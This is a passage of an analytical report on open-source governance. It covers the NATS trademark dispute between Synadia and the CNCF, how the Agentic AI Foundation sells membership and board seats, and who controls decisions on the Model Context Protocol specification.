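NATS had 44 contributors when CNCF (2018) announced that it would host the project. The foundation's charter requires the owner of a new project to transfer its trademark and logo to the Linux Foundation, the CNCF's parent. According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the Integrity of Open Source* (2025), Collison promised in writing to do so.

A dispute with a baseball team delayed the transfer of the NATS trademarks to the CNCF. Apcera, Synadia's predecessor, had applied to register the name in 2016, and Docket Alarm's *NATS.IO* lists oppositions from the Washington Nationals, whose fans call them the Nats. The CNCF paid for lawyers to work on the dispute in 2018 and 2019, and rejected settlement terms that might have limited how the community could use the name. It then offered to let Synadia either keep "NATS" as its own brand while the open-source project took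 a new name, or settle the dispute and then hand over the trademarks. Synadia chose to settle.

The US trademark office registered the logo and the name NATS.IO to Synadia on 8 December 2020. The CNCF paid Synadia $10,000 towards its legal costs, but Synadia never transferred the registrations, and the foundation apparently didn't notice for more than four years. Its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, told Runtime (*How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*) that the CNCF had more than 200 projects and had assumed their owners would follow the rules. Collison told Runtime that Synadia had thought it only had to transfer the registrations when NATS graduated, meaning when it reached the CNCF's highest level of maturity. Synadia was wrong about the rules, which is surprising because Collison had been on the foundation's first governing board.

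The legal assets were therefore split when the dispute began.

| | Before the dispute | Synadia's demand | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trademark registrations | Synadia | Synadia keeps them | Linux Foundation |
| nats.io domain name | CNCF | Synadia | CNCF |
| GitHub repositories | CNCF | Synadia | CNCF |
| Licence for new server versions | Apache 2.0 | Business Source License | Apache 2.0 |

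In American law, a trademark registration is evidence of ownership, though a court can overrule it, and a trademark's owner can make others stop using the name. If Synadia's claim had held up, the CNCF would have controlled the NATS website and repository but would have had to rename the project.

The argument depended on the difference between promising to transfer rights and transferring them. Synadia's lawyers said that its agreement to the CNCF's rules was "not an actual assignment of any rights" and was too vague to enforce. Under the Linux Foundation's 2022 contribution form, the donor assigns the trademarks by signing, which leaves much less room for this defence.

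### Five weeks in 2025

Synadia's lawyers wrote to the CNCF on 27 March, demanding the NATS domain and repositories by 10 April. According to heise online's *Is a split imminent?*, they called NATS a failure as a CNCF project because almost all its growth had come from Synadia's work and money. Collison sent a more conciliatory proposal on 9 April, in which he put Synadia's investment at $30 million and offered to cover the costs of the change.

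The proposal also called for moving the server to the Business Source License (BSL), which lets anyone read and modify the code but restricts commercial use, typically by forbidding others to sell a competing service. Under the BSL, each version becomes open source after a fixed delay of up to four years. Synadia intended a two-year delay, so a version released in June 2025 would have become open source in June 2027.

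On 23 April, the Linux Foundation petitioned the trademark office to cancel both registrations, and the CNCF published its account the next day. The CNCF complained that maintainers affiliated with Synadia appeared to have voted in private to leave. The foundation said Synadia was free to stop contributing or to develop a fork under another name, but could not "claw back" a community project. The CNCF also began a review of the project's health and appealed for new maintainers.

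Users of NATS had also started to object. wasmCloud, another CNCF project, runs small portable programs and uses NATS to carry messages between them. In *Statement on proposed changes to CNCF NATS.io licensing and ownership*, Randall (2025) wrote for wasmCloud's core team that the BSL was not open source "in practice or philosophy".

Collison replied on 25 April in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io* (Collison, 2025), denying that Synadia had ever considered "blanket relicensing" and promising that an open version of the server would always be available. However, the CNCF quoted the exit proposal as stating that Synadia "will adopt" the BSL for the server. Both statements can be true if "blanket" includes the client libraries, which connect other programs to the server, because Synadia meant to leave those open, though the server was the part that mattered commercially.

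He also said that improvements to NATS's stability and documentation had led some organisations that depended on it to stop paying Synadia for support, a problem the foundation's statement had not addressed. Collison said that Synadia had approached the CNCF about a joint announcement because the alternative was "forced archival", in which the foundation keeps a project's trademark but stops supporting it.

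Four days later Collison told Runtime that Synadia intended to transfer the trademark because the damage to the ecosystem was "not worth it for anyone". On 1 May, CNCF (2025) and Synadia jointly announced that Synadia would assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation and the CNCF would keep the domain and the repositories. NATS would stay under Apache 2.0, and Synadia would use a new name if it ever forked the server for a proprietary product.

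The settlement gave the foundation more than its cancellation petitions could have, since cancelling a registration doesn't transfer it to anyone. Gleanmark's *Synadia Communications Inc*, which copies US trademark records, now lists both marks among Synadia's previous ones, so the transfer seems to have gone through.

### 97 per cent of the work

Synadia's main argument, as Collison wrote, was that the company and its predecessor had funded about 97 per cent of the contributions to the NATS server. The most active contributor whom neither company had employed or contracted ranked 22nd. The CNCF pointed out that more than 700 other organisations had contributed to NATS.

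Both figures could be right. In a project with 30,000 contributions, 3 per cent is 900, enough for 700 organisations to make at least one each. The figures probably also cover different code. Collison's is for the server alone, while NATS as a whole includes client libraries for more than 40 programming languages, which are easier for outsiders to work on.

If Collison's figure is right, the server's elephant factor is one and its Herfindahl index is at least 0.94, the square of 0.97. Meta's share of PyTorch is modest by comparison. The 97 per cent is the company's own figure, and it is a lifetime count, which favours the founder. A count of recent contributions might have shown a slightly larger share for outsiders, but the CNCF's appeal for maintainers suggests that it had no replacements ready.

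If Synadia had left and taken its staff, NATS would have kept running, because nobody can withdraw the Apache licence from versions already released. But fixing the next serious security flaw would have required someone who understood the server well, and the 21 people who had contributed most had all worked for Synadia or Apcera at some point. The Stack described it as "very unclear" whether anyone else would step up. Users could have paid engineers to learn the code, accepted Synadia's restricted version or moved to another messaging system. When Rackspace withdrew from quark, its networking project in OpenStack, nobody took over, but NATS had far more users with a reason to try.

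In its statement, the CNCF asked readers to imagine Google trying to take back Kubernetes. The comparison works for the trademark but not for the labour, because engineers at Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat could have continued the work if Google had left. The CNCF had spent more than $90,000 on two security audits for NATS and promoted it at events, but after seven years no second company had a comparable team working on it.

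An opinion piece in heise online argued that Collison could have forked NATS with little loss, because not much of the original would have been left if he had moved his developers to a new project. Synadia employed nearly everyone who could do the work, and the licence already allowed it to copy the code. But Collison chose a legal fight with the foundation over starting again under a new name, so the name must have been worth a lot to him. He told Runtime that he had put 15 years into the brand, and that he had not wanted to give it up during the baseball dispute either. The foundation needed Synadia's engineers at least as badly as he needed the name, which probably explains why both sides settled so quickly.

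### Who has to change the name

Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 generally don't stop a company from releasing its future versions under a closed licence, but if the project splits, the side that doesn't own the name has to start again under a new one.

Terraform, which creates servers and networks from descriptions that engineers write in text files, had no foundation. HashiCorp owned the name, and in August 2023 it moved future versions from an open-source licence to the BSL. Anyone who kept installing updates received the new terms with them. The companies that objected had to copy the last open version, call it OpenTofu and persuade users to switch. The Linux Foundation took in the fork that September. By March 2026, according to CNCF, OpenTofu had held an event at every main CNCF conference for two years.

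Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, followed the same pattern in March 2024, when the company that owned it put new versions under more restrictive terms. About a week later, the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, backed by Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Oracle. In May 2025, the month NATS's future was settled, Redis again offered an open-source licence as one option. By then, many of its outside contributors had left for Valkey.

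When a foundation holds a project's name, a company that wants different terms has to leave. Grafana, which sells monitoring software, forked the CNCF's Cortex project in 2022 and called its version Mimir, while Cortex continued under its old name.

| Project | Owner of the name | Company that wanted new terms | Who had to take a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | HashiCorp | HashiCorp | Its opponents, as OpenTofu |
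| Redis | Redis | Redis | Its opponents, as Valkey |
| Cortex | Linux Foundation | Grafana | Grafana, as Mimir |
| NATS | Disputed until May 2025 | Synadia | Nobody, because Synadia dropped the plan |

This protection matters most to users who don't follow licensing news. A routine update to a company-owned project can bring a new licence, whereas a foundation's updates stay open and people get the restricted version only if they choose it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told The Stack that the foundation was right to refuse because letting donors take back what they gave would defeat the purpose of the donation. He doubted that every company giving up a trademark understands that the decision is permanent.

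A successful fork also needs people to maintain it. Valkey's backers already employed engineers who had maintained Redis, and OpenTofu's founders sold services built on Terraform. Opponents of Synadia's plan would have had the project's original name, which neither of those forks had, but hardly any of its experienced developers.

### NATS since the settlement

Some users remained cautious. At a meeting on 7 May, wasmCloud (2025) welcomed the agreement but kept working to let users replace NATS with another way of carrying messages. In June, the CNCF's governing board heard an account of the dispute, and a member then asked when an audit of the foundation's current projects would be complete (CNCF, 2025). The audit may well have been about trademarks, given the timing.

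Synadia turned to selling additions to NATS. In *Synadia and the NATS project*, dated 13 May, Collison (2025) wrote that the company had been considering a BSL version but would now concentrate on a paid security gateway and on tools for monitoring and running large systems. In April he had described a similar idea. Synadia had first thought of leaving some advanced features out of the open server and licensing them separately, but then decided that putting everything into one server under the BSL would be more "community-minded". The settlement may therefore have kept the NATS server open, but without some features whose code users could otherwise have read and, after two years, used freely. DataStax had made a similar choice with Cassandra.

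In December 2025 Synadia applied to register the trademark SynapseMQ, which the company itself would own, for software that sends and queues messages.

The NATS server was still under Apache 2.0 when version 2.14.5 came out in August 2026 (NATS, 2026). On 10 November, CNCF (2026) announced that the project had graduated and that more than 2,000 companies used it. NATS's *Support* page lists Luxant Solutions, a firm run by a maintainer outside Synadia, among the businesses that sell support for the software. But both maintainers interviewed for *Data center telemetry runs on NATS as it graduates from CNCF* (Stevens, 2026), published that week, worked for Synadia.

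## The Agentic AI Foundation: seats, fees and powers

The Linux Foundation hosts the main agent protocols through the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for written instructions to coding agents. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, an open-source agent that works with any company's language model.

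Membership more than doubled between February and October 2026. The board's chair, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, counted 146 members on 24 February (Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). He noted that the 97 new members were more than double the number that joined the CNCF in its first six months. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put the total at 247 in August, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 305 on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) pointed out that the October announcement gave two figures for the latest quarter's new members, 60 and 58, of which only 58 matches the rise from 247 to 305.

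The AAIF also grew from three projects to ten. Six of the ten came from companies that hold the foundation's most expensive memberships: two each from Anthropic and OpenAI, goose from Block, and A2A, which Google had already given to the Linux Foundation. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) credits two of the others to Hugging Face and Alibaba. The last two, agentgateway and Agent Router, both direct traffic between AI applications, models and tools, and the foundation accepted both instead of choosing between them.

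### What membership buys

The Agentic AI Foundation sells three levels of membership and gives away a fourth.

| Level | Yearly fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Seats and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight) | $350,000 | A board seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One board seat, which all Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | No part in choosing the board |
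| Associate | Free | No vote and no board seat |

Organisations that don't yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. Associate membership is for non-profits, universities and government bodies that the foundation approves.

The membership page marks Platinum as "Not Available", so a company that wants its own seat has to wait until one of the eight Platinum members leaves. All eight are American. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and donated one of the AAIF's ten projects, joined as a Gold member.

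Gold members probably pay more in total than the eight Platinum members, but they share one director while each Platinum member has its own. The foundation's announcements and website name at least 31 organisations that have joined at the Gold level. If all of them are still members and pay the lower price, they contribute $6.2 million a year, compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members. Zhong Wu of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, took the Gold seat in January 2026. Eighteen of the 31 joined the following month, so they had no part in choosing Wu.

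Gold and individual members had more say over OpenStack's first board than they have at the AAIF, with each group choosing a third of the directors. The CNCF reserves two board seats for developers, but the AAIF's published list of directors includes nobody elected by developers.

### Who held the seats in July 2026

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight directors in July 2026. The foundation's page for the Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, listed one person from each Platinum member.

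| Employer | Governing Board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Chair | Member |
| Anthropic | Member | Chair |
| Block | Not listed | Member |
| Bloomberg | Member | Member |
| Cloudflare | Member | Member |
| Google | Treasurer | Member |
| Microsoft | Member | Co-chair |
| OpenAI | Member | Member |
| Shopify | Member, for the Gold level | None |

It is unclear whether Block still has a director. Block probably remained a Platinum member, because goose's creator represented it on the Technical Committee and the foundation had no Platinum place to sell. Its board seat may have been vacant. Block's former head of open source, Manik Surtani, is now the AAIF's chief technology officer. If he was Block's director, the company may not have replaced him.

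Some directors have experience elsewhere in open source. Nalley was president of the Apache Software Foundation, which gives companies no seats, for four years. Chris DiBona, Microsoft's director, founded and ran Google's open-source office. Nick Cooper, who represents OpenAI, is also a core maintainer of MCP, so he helps decide both how the foundation spends its money and what goes into its best-known protocol. Anthropic's director is an intellectual property lawyer.

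### Counting the seats by interest

No company has more than one director, so no company can decide alone. How neutral the AAIF is in the stronger sense depends on how narrowly one defines an interest in the protocols.

| Employer's interest | Board (eight listed directors) | Technical Committee (eight members) |
|---|---|---|
| Develops the leading AI models | 3: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3: the same |
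| Sells agents, or services for building and running them | 6: the same three plus Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft | 6: the same |
| Sells something else and uses agents in it | 2: Bloomberg and Shopify | 2: Block and Bloomberg |
| Has no product that gains from the protocols | 0 | 0 |

If Block does have a director, the board has nine members, three of them in the group that mainly uses agents.

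That group comes closest to neutrality on the board. Bloomberg sells financial data and news, and its director on the board runs the platform its teams use to build AI systems. Like Apple with Cassandra, it wants software that works and may not care much whose design wins. But agents will also try to fetch Bloomberg's data, so the company has a stake in any rule about permissions or payment. Shopify's interest is more direct, since an agent that shops for someone could replace the website they used to browse.

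The three model developers can't outvote the rest, but with Amazon and Microsoft they would have five votes, a majority whether the total is eight or nine. These five companies compete fiercely, but Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A limit on seats per employer would not account for these investments, and neither does the count above.

### What the board decides

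The board sets the Agentic AI Foundation's strategy and controls its budget. It also appointed the Technical Committee, which writes the requirements for new projects. The foundation has advertised influence over the budget and project approval as a benefit of Platinum membership. Gold members have one vote on the board and none on the committee.

In February the board set up seven working groups, on subjects such as security, identity and purchases by agents. They are open to members of every level and write proposals for the board and the committee. Nalley wrote that a Platinum member chaired each group, but also wrote in the same post that the chairs came from the Platinum and Gold levels. By May, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page listed no chairs from Platinum companies, and OpenAI and Google had only a co-chair each. IBM and Cisco each supplied two chairs, and Diagrid,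 a small software company, supplied a chair and a co-chair, so these three companies held six of the fourteen posts.

The working groups give other companies a real chance to shape the first draft. A company that spends two years on a proposal about how agents prove their identity will know the subject better than most directors, and a board with no alternative text may accept most of the proposal. But the Platinum companies can still vote down a result they don't like, because they hold eight of the nine votes on the board and all the votes on the committee.

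The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can attend or watch the recordings. This makes it easier for outsiders to see who argued for what, even if they can't vote.

### Whether it can overrule a project's maintainers

The foundation's charter ought to settle whether the board can reverse a change that the MCP maintainers have accepted. The membership page makes every member's benefits subject to an "AAIF Charter", but the Agentic AI Foundation's index of its own website in October 2026 has no entry for the charter, though it lists pages for the board, the committee and the staff. Members presumably see the charter, since it governs their benefits. Developers who are thinking of donating a project, or of building a business on one, would want to read it too.

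The available evidence suggests that the board can't overrule maintainers. Under the Linux Foundation's membership agreement for LF Networking, its fund for networking software, each project's charter governs its technical oversight. Another Linux Foundation fund uses nearly the same clause, and the AAIF's agreement may well do the same. Nalley also wrote that each project's governance model would define how it makes changes. MCP's rules give the AAIF's directors no vote as directors. The boards above PyTorch and Kubernetes also leave technical decisions to others.

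A board with no say over the code can still affect a project through money. It can decide whether to pay for a security audit and which projects to promote at its conferences. It can also admit a competitor. None of this would force the MCP maintainers to drop a feature, and a project that large companies depend on could probably manage without the foundation's money. A small project with one maintainer might find it harder to ignore what the board wants.

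### How a project gets in

A project applies through a form on GitHub, and the Technical Committee checks the project's condition before deciding whether to accept it. The Agentic AI Foundation tells applicants that it will provide accepted projects with infrastructure and publicity, while each project's own team keeps doing the work.

At first the AAIF had two levels for active projects, Growth and Impact, and even the lower one required successful production use "at a wide scale". Surtani (2026) explained in *Catch Them Early* that the foundation had copied this test from the CNCF, which began with Kubernetes, a project built on a decade of Google's experience. Agent software is only about two years old, and useful projects kept failing the test. One had impressive benchmark results but only one maintainer, and in another, the company that started the project wrote most of the commits.

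The board and the committee therefore added a third level, called Sandbox, for younger projects. An applicant needs a working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a convincing argument that the project should exist. Accepted projects get basic infrastructure and "a neutral flag, nothing more", with no funding, marketing or security scanning. Each project has a checkpoint after six months and a year to apply for Growth. If it doesn't apply, the committee discusses whether to archive it.

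To reach Growth, a project now needs three things:

- two unaffiliated organisations that use it in production
- commits from at least two organisations over six months
- a written plan that a sponsor on the Technical Committee accepts

The rule about commits is weak protection against control by one company. A project passes even if its founder makes 97 of every 100 commits, about the share that Synadia claimed for the NATS server, and another company makes the rest. Apache's guideline that no single company be vital to a project is stricter. The AAIF's highest level, Impact, has stricter community requirements than Growth. Surtani concedes that the two-organisation rule is a judgement call and expects people to challenge it.

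Finding a sponsor could also be difficult. Every member of the Technical Committee works for a Platinum company, so a start-up whose protocol competes with a product from Google or Anthropic has to find a sponsor among its competitors and their business partners. The eight companies have different interests, so one of them will probably agree. But a project that threatened all eight, such as one that made it easy for users to move their data between rival agents, would have nobody else to ask.

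Surtani, who helps to shape which projects join, no longer works for a member company. Neither does the executive director, Mazin Gilbert, who came from Google and AT&T, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Staff* page. The staff come closest to neutral of everyone with influence over the AAIF, although members' fees presumably pay their salaries and they have spent their careers in the same industry.

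### The argument for the foundation, and its critics

Nalley says the AAIF exists to keep these technologies from developing under "the proprietary control of a few companies". His main evidence is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show interactive forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, which Nalley says MCP's move to neutral governance made possible. The extension came out on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the AAIF began.

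That timing makes it hard to give the foundation much credit. OpenAI had supported MCP since March 2025, when Anthropic still owned it, and two companies rarely agree on a standard and release it in several products within seven weeks. The promise of a donation may still have helped, as the PyTorch study suggests it did with chip makers. A better test would be a case where one of the large companies wanted something, the others refused, and the company accepted the result and stayed.

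Surtani argues instead that neutral governance is easy to set up while a project is young, but that setting it up later causes fights. His example is OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two overlapping tools for following a request through a large system. He says the difficulties in merging them were over governance, not technical. Kubernetes only partly supports his argument, because its rules came late but Google's own staff helped write them.

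Surtani acknowledges that a foundation that lowers its entry requirements can look as if it is collecting projects, but he says the one-year deadline will push out those that don't develop. He promises to publish the number of acceptances, graduations and archivals each year, and says that if the foundation hasn't archived anything in two years, it has been too cautious. This is a good commitment because anyone can check it, but the figures would not show whether the remaining projects are independent of the companies that donated them. To help show that, the foundation could also publish the share of each project's commits that comes from its largest contributor.

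Gamba and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that user organisations and public-interest groups have no formal standing in the AAIF. Nalley argues that many companies are better than a few, but that doesn't address their objection.

### How public bodies take part

Several organisations without a commercial interest have joined. The October announcement names the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, among the new Associate members. SLAC, a national physics laboratory, joined in the same quarter. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* lists earlier Associates, including Consumer Reports, the US Army and two other national laboratories. Associates can take part in working groups and propose new ones with the foundation's approval, but they have no vote.

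Consumer Reports is the kind of organisation that Gamba and colleagues had in mind, but its membership only partly meets their objection. Its staff can sit in a working group and explain why a permission screen will mislead people, but they cannot make the other members compromise. Not all Associates are neutral. Mozilla, which also joined in the autumn, makes the Firefox browser and will have to decide whether to support WebMCP, the web-page proposal that Apple opposes.

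The Gates Foundation instead joined as a Gold member. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* presents this as a way to bring the needs of underserved communities into the work. Among the members the AAIF has named, the Gates Foundation is the clearest case of a neutral party with a formal say in choosing the board. Its say is small, because it is one of at least 31 organisations that share one seat out of nine. A charity that can't afford $200,000 a year doesn't get even that much say.

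A standards body can influence agent protocols without joining the AAIF. MCP's optional logins use OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lets one program act for a user without having the user's password. Some of the security work that Nalley describes involves adapting OAuth to connections between programs that have not connected before. The MCP maintainers can decide which parts of OAuth to require, but they can't change OAuth itself without going through the IETF, where a university researcher and a Google engineer have the same formal standing.

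## Model Context Protocol: who decides after Anthropic's donation

Eight people decide what goes into MCP's specification, including which parts of OAuth it requires, and at least three of them work for Anthropic. Two of those three, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other six. Soria Parra created MCP with a colleague at Anthropic, and Delimarsky joined Anthropic from Microsoft.

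The donation did not change the Leads' powers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers announced in December 2025 that each project in the Agentic AI Foundation kept "full autonomy" over its technical direction, so the foundation's board can't outvote the Leads.

### Who appoints whom

The Model Context Protocol governance page and Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* set out five ranks.

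| Rank | How someone gets there | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Takes part in any way | Reports problems, comments, drafts proposals |
| Member | Two Members or Maintainers from different organisations sponsor them, or one Core or Lead Maintainer does | Submits changes to the specification; can lead a working group |
| Maintainer | Core Maintainers approve them, normally after six months as a Member | Accepts changes in one area, such as a software kit |
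| Core Maintainer | A Lead appoints them or approves their nomination | Votes on the specification; can overrule Maintainers by majority vote and remove them |
| Lead Maintainer | The remaining Lead appoints them | Can veto any decision; appoints and removes Core Maintainers |

Contributors do not vote on these appointments, unlike in Kubernetes. The rules list no required grounds for removing a Core Maintainer, and Leads are asked only to explain their reasoning in public. Either Lead can act alone, and there is no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two.

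Under the ladder, Leads are supposed to act only on contested governance questions or when the Core Maintainers can't reach a decision. But that is guidance on when to step in, and the governance page still gives them a veto over everything.

Leads also administer all of the project's infrastructure, and Anthropic promised at the donation to keep maintaining its core. The foundation holds MCP's legal assets, but people at Anthropic still have administrative access, much as Google's staff did for years after Google donated Kubernetes.

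The ladder was modelled on Kubernetes. In *MCP Contributor Ladder*, Soria Parra and Novotny (2026) wanted to "prevent organizational capture while welcoming participation from outside Anthropic". Novotny had helped set up Kubernetes' first steering committee while working at Google. Their safeguard requires sponsors from two organisations, but only for new Members, the lowest rank that needs approval, and a single Core Maintainer can stand in for both sponsors. They did not copy the rule that limits each employer to a third of Kubernetes' committee. Applied to a group of eight, that rule would allow Anthropic two seats.

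### From idea to specification

Suppose a company that makes hospital software wants every MCP tool that handles patient records to carry a warning label. It would need a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which MCP requires for new features, for changes that break existing software and for anything controversial. Anyone can write one. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out what happens next:

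1. The company persuades a working group to sponsor the proposal. If no group does so within 180 days, the project closes it, though a sponsor can revive it later.
2. The company builds a working prototype, because a written design without code isn't enough.
3. The sponsor submits the proposal for review. Release managers, whom the Core Maintainers choose, order the queue by how well each proposal fits the project's roadmap and then by date.
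4. The Core Maintainers vote over seven days. The proposal needs the support of more than half of the whole group, so staying away has the same effect as voting against.
5. The company adds the specification text, a full implementation and any tests the change requires. The sponsor then marks the proposal as final.

The Leads count as voters here, so five of the eight must vote in favour. If five vote against, the proposal fails, and any other result sends it back for revision.

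The fixed threshold is new. Until late November 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* left decisions to the Core Maintainers' meeting every two weeks and did not specify how many votes a proposal needed. Under the new rule, a majority of those attending a meeting is not enough to adopt a proposal, which protects absent members. Under the same text, the Leads "keep their existing authority", so one of them can still veto a proposal that wins the vote.

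Sponsors have a lot of influence over the process. Under a change that Model Context Protocol (2025) announced eleven days before the donation, the sponsor records each step in a proposal's progress, and the author can't. Core Maintainers can sponsor proposals too, but usually sponsor only their own. An outsider therefore depends on a working group. This barrier is lower than it sounds, because any Member can lead a working group, and a Google engineer used one to bring about the largest change in MCP's history.

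### Rules written before the handover

Soria Parra (2025), in *Model Context Protocol Governance*, proposed the hierarchy on 8 July 2025, and the Model Context Protocol blog announced it on 31 July. Soria Parra described it as "effectively how the project decisions are made today". The document therefore put in writing the authority that MCP's two creators, Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, already had, and named both as Leads. It gave seats to individuals instead of companies, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization".

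The hierarchy had no procedure for replacing a Lead or changing the rules. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) supplied both on 5 December 2025, four days before the donation. Soria Parra both wrote and sponsored the proposal. If a Lead leaves, any remaining Lead appoints the successor. If none remains, the Core Maintainers choose one by majority vote within 30 days. Only Leads can propose a change to the rules, and two thirds of all Core Maintainers must approve it in a recorded vote.

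Soria Parra rejected three alternatives. Electing new Leads could be slow and disruptive, and letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the rules unstable. A 30-day comment period seemed excessive for a group that meets so often, so the minimum is five days, which Soria Parra thought would include at least one meeting. But the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks, so most five-day periods will fall between meetings.

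When it donated the protocol, Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that the governance model would "remain unchanged". The maintainers told users in their own announcement that little would change for MCP. Both statements fairly described who held power. However, the amendment procedure was then a proposal less than a week old, and the Model Context Protocol governance page still did not include it at the end of May 2026, but did by 3 December.

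The timing looks suspicious, because a founder who wanted to keep control would write this rule just before giving a project away. But a careful maintainer would also want to settle the succession before a handover. The procedure gave the other Core Maintainers some protection, since nothing in writing had previously stopped the Leads from changing the rules as they liked, though it let only the Leads start a change.

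LF Projects, LLC must also approve any change to MCP's governance, but the rules give it no way to propose one.

### The people and their employers

The membership of the Core Maintainers changed much more in 2026 than the rules did. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) announced that Inna Harper and Basil Hosmer were leaving and that Peter Alexander of Anthropic, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Kurtis Van Gent of Google were joining. Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services joined in April. Core Maintainer Nick Aldridge stepped down some time after May.

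| Person | Role | Employer | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic | October 2026 |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic | April 2026 |
| Peter Alexander | Core | Anthropic | January 2026 |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core | Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core | Google | November 2026 |
| Clare Liguori | Core | Amazon Web Services | April 2026 |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI | October 2026 |
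| Paul Carleton | Core | Unconfirmed | – |

At least seven of the eight Core Maintainers work for five companies, all of which hold Platinum seats in the Agentic AI Foundation. At most one of the foundation's other members, of which there are about 300, employs a Core Maintainer.

The most important change was in who held the Lead role. When MCP joined the foundation, GitHub described Delimarsky as a principal engineer at Microsoft. By 8 April 2026, when the Model Context Protocol blog announced his promotion to Lead, he was working for Anthropic. Spahr-Summers had stepped down by then, so Soria Parra was the only Lead and could choose the successor alone under the new procedure.

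Delimarsky was a strong candidate on merit, having co-written MCP's login rules and led the November 2025 release of the specification. But if he had stayed at Microsoft and still become a Lead, two competing companies would each have employed someone with a veto. Instead, Anthropic employs both Leads. Under MCP's rules, a job change has no effect, whereas the Kubernetes election policy would have required a company above its limit to give up a seat.

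### Counting the votes

The number of people who vote on a rule change depends on whether the Leads count as Core Maintainers. The governance page lists the six Core Maintainers separately, but it also describes the Leads as part of the group, and the SEP guidelines count them as voters on ordinary proposals, so eight voters is more likely than six. The table shows both cases, and its ranges allow for the possibility that Carleton works for Anthropic.

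| Amending the rules | Leads count (8 voters) | Leads don't count (6 voters) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 6 | 4 |
| Votes of Anthropic's employees | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Votes of everyone else | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Can Anthropic's employees defeat an amendment by voting? | Yes | No |
| Do the others have enough votes without them? | No | Yes |
| Do Anthropic's employees have enough votes alone? | No | No |

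If there are eight voters, three votes against an amendment can defeat it, and Anthropic's employees have at least three. If there are six, the other voters have enough votes to pass an amendment, but only after a Lead proposes it. On either reading, the rules can't change unless at least one Anthropic employee wants them to.

Anthropic can't rewrite the rules alone either, because its employees would need two or three votes from other companies. The Leads could get round this by changing who votes. If Carleton works elsewhere, removing four of the five voters from outside Anthropic would leave its employees with three votes out of four. The companies concerned would object loudly, and LF Projects could then refuse the amendment. Its approval would probably matter most in this situation.

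Votes on ordinary proposals are closer, and the balance depends on whether Carleton works for Anthropic. If not, the five outsiders could, if they agreed, adopt a change that all three Anthropic employees opposed. If so, the group splits four to four, and neither side could adopt or reject anything alone. This balance matters less than it appears to because the Leads have a veto.

All these calculations assume that colleagues vote together. Engineers at one company often disagree about design, and nothing suggests that Anthropic tells its employees how to vote. The calculations show what would happen if a question mattered enough to the company for its employees to vote together.

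### Removing a Lead

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that MCP has no mechanism for removing a Lead, which is very nearly right. Leads hold the position for life, and the ladder has rules for inactive Members, Maintainers and Core Maintainers but not for inactive Leads.

Two clauses come close to letting others remove a Lead. One allows the project to revoke any role for misconduct or long absence "following appropriate review", but it doesn't specify who would review a Lead. The other allows the Core Maintainers to decide that a Lead is "unable to continue serving" if the Lead can't give notice, which seems to be meant for cases such as serious illness. If anyone stretched either clause to force out an unwilling Lead, that Lead could veto the decision and remove the people who made it.

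Neither clause covers a Lead who participates and behaves well but has lost everyone's confidence. In Kubernetes, six of the seven steering committee members can remove a colleague. The Linux Foundation could perhaps use its ownership of MCP's name and repositories to force a change of leadership, but it has promised not to dictate the project's technical direction.

### Who writes the proposals

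The Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page lists 17,327 contributors from 3,688 organisations. Neither the foundation nor the project seems to publish each employer's share of the work, which is needed to calculate the elephant factor or the Herfindahl index. The page also dates MCP's first commit to July 2019, more than five years before Anthropic released the protocol, so the totals probably include older code from elsewhere, or the date is a mistake.

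Adopted proposals are a better guide to influence over the specification than commits. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index of SEPs listed 46 adopted proposals: 31 concern the protocol itself, ten the project's procedures and five its optional extensions. The index gives titles, types and dates but no authors. Other project documents identify who was behind seven of the 46.

| Adopted proposal | Who was behind it | Employer at the time |
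|---|---|---|
| Governance hierarchy (SEP-932) | Soria Parra | Anthropic |
| Succession and amendments (SEP-2085) | Soria Parra | Anthropic |
| Contributor ladder (SEP-2148) | Soria Parra and Novotny | Anthropic; Novotny's unconfirmed |
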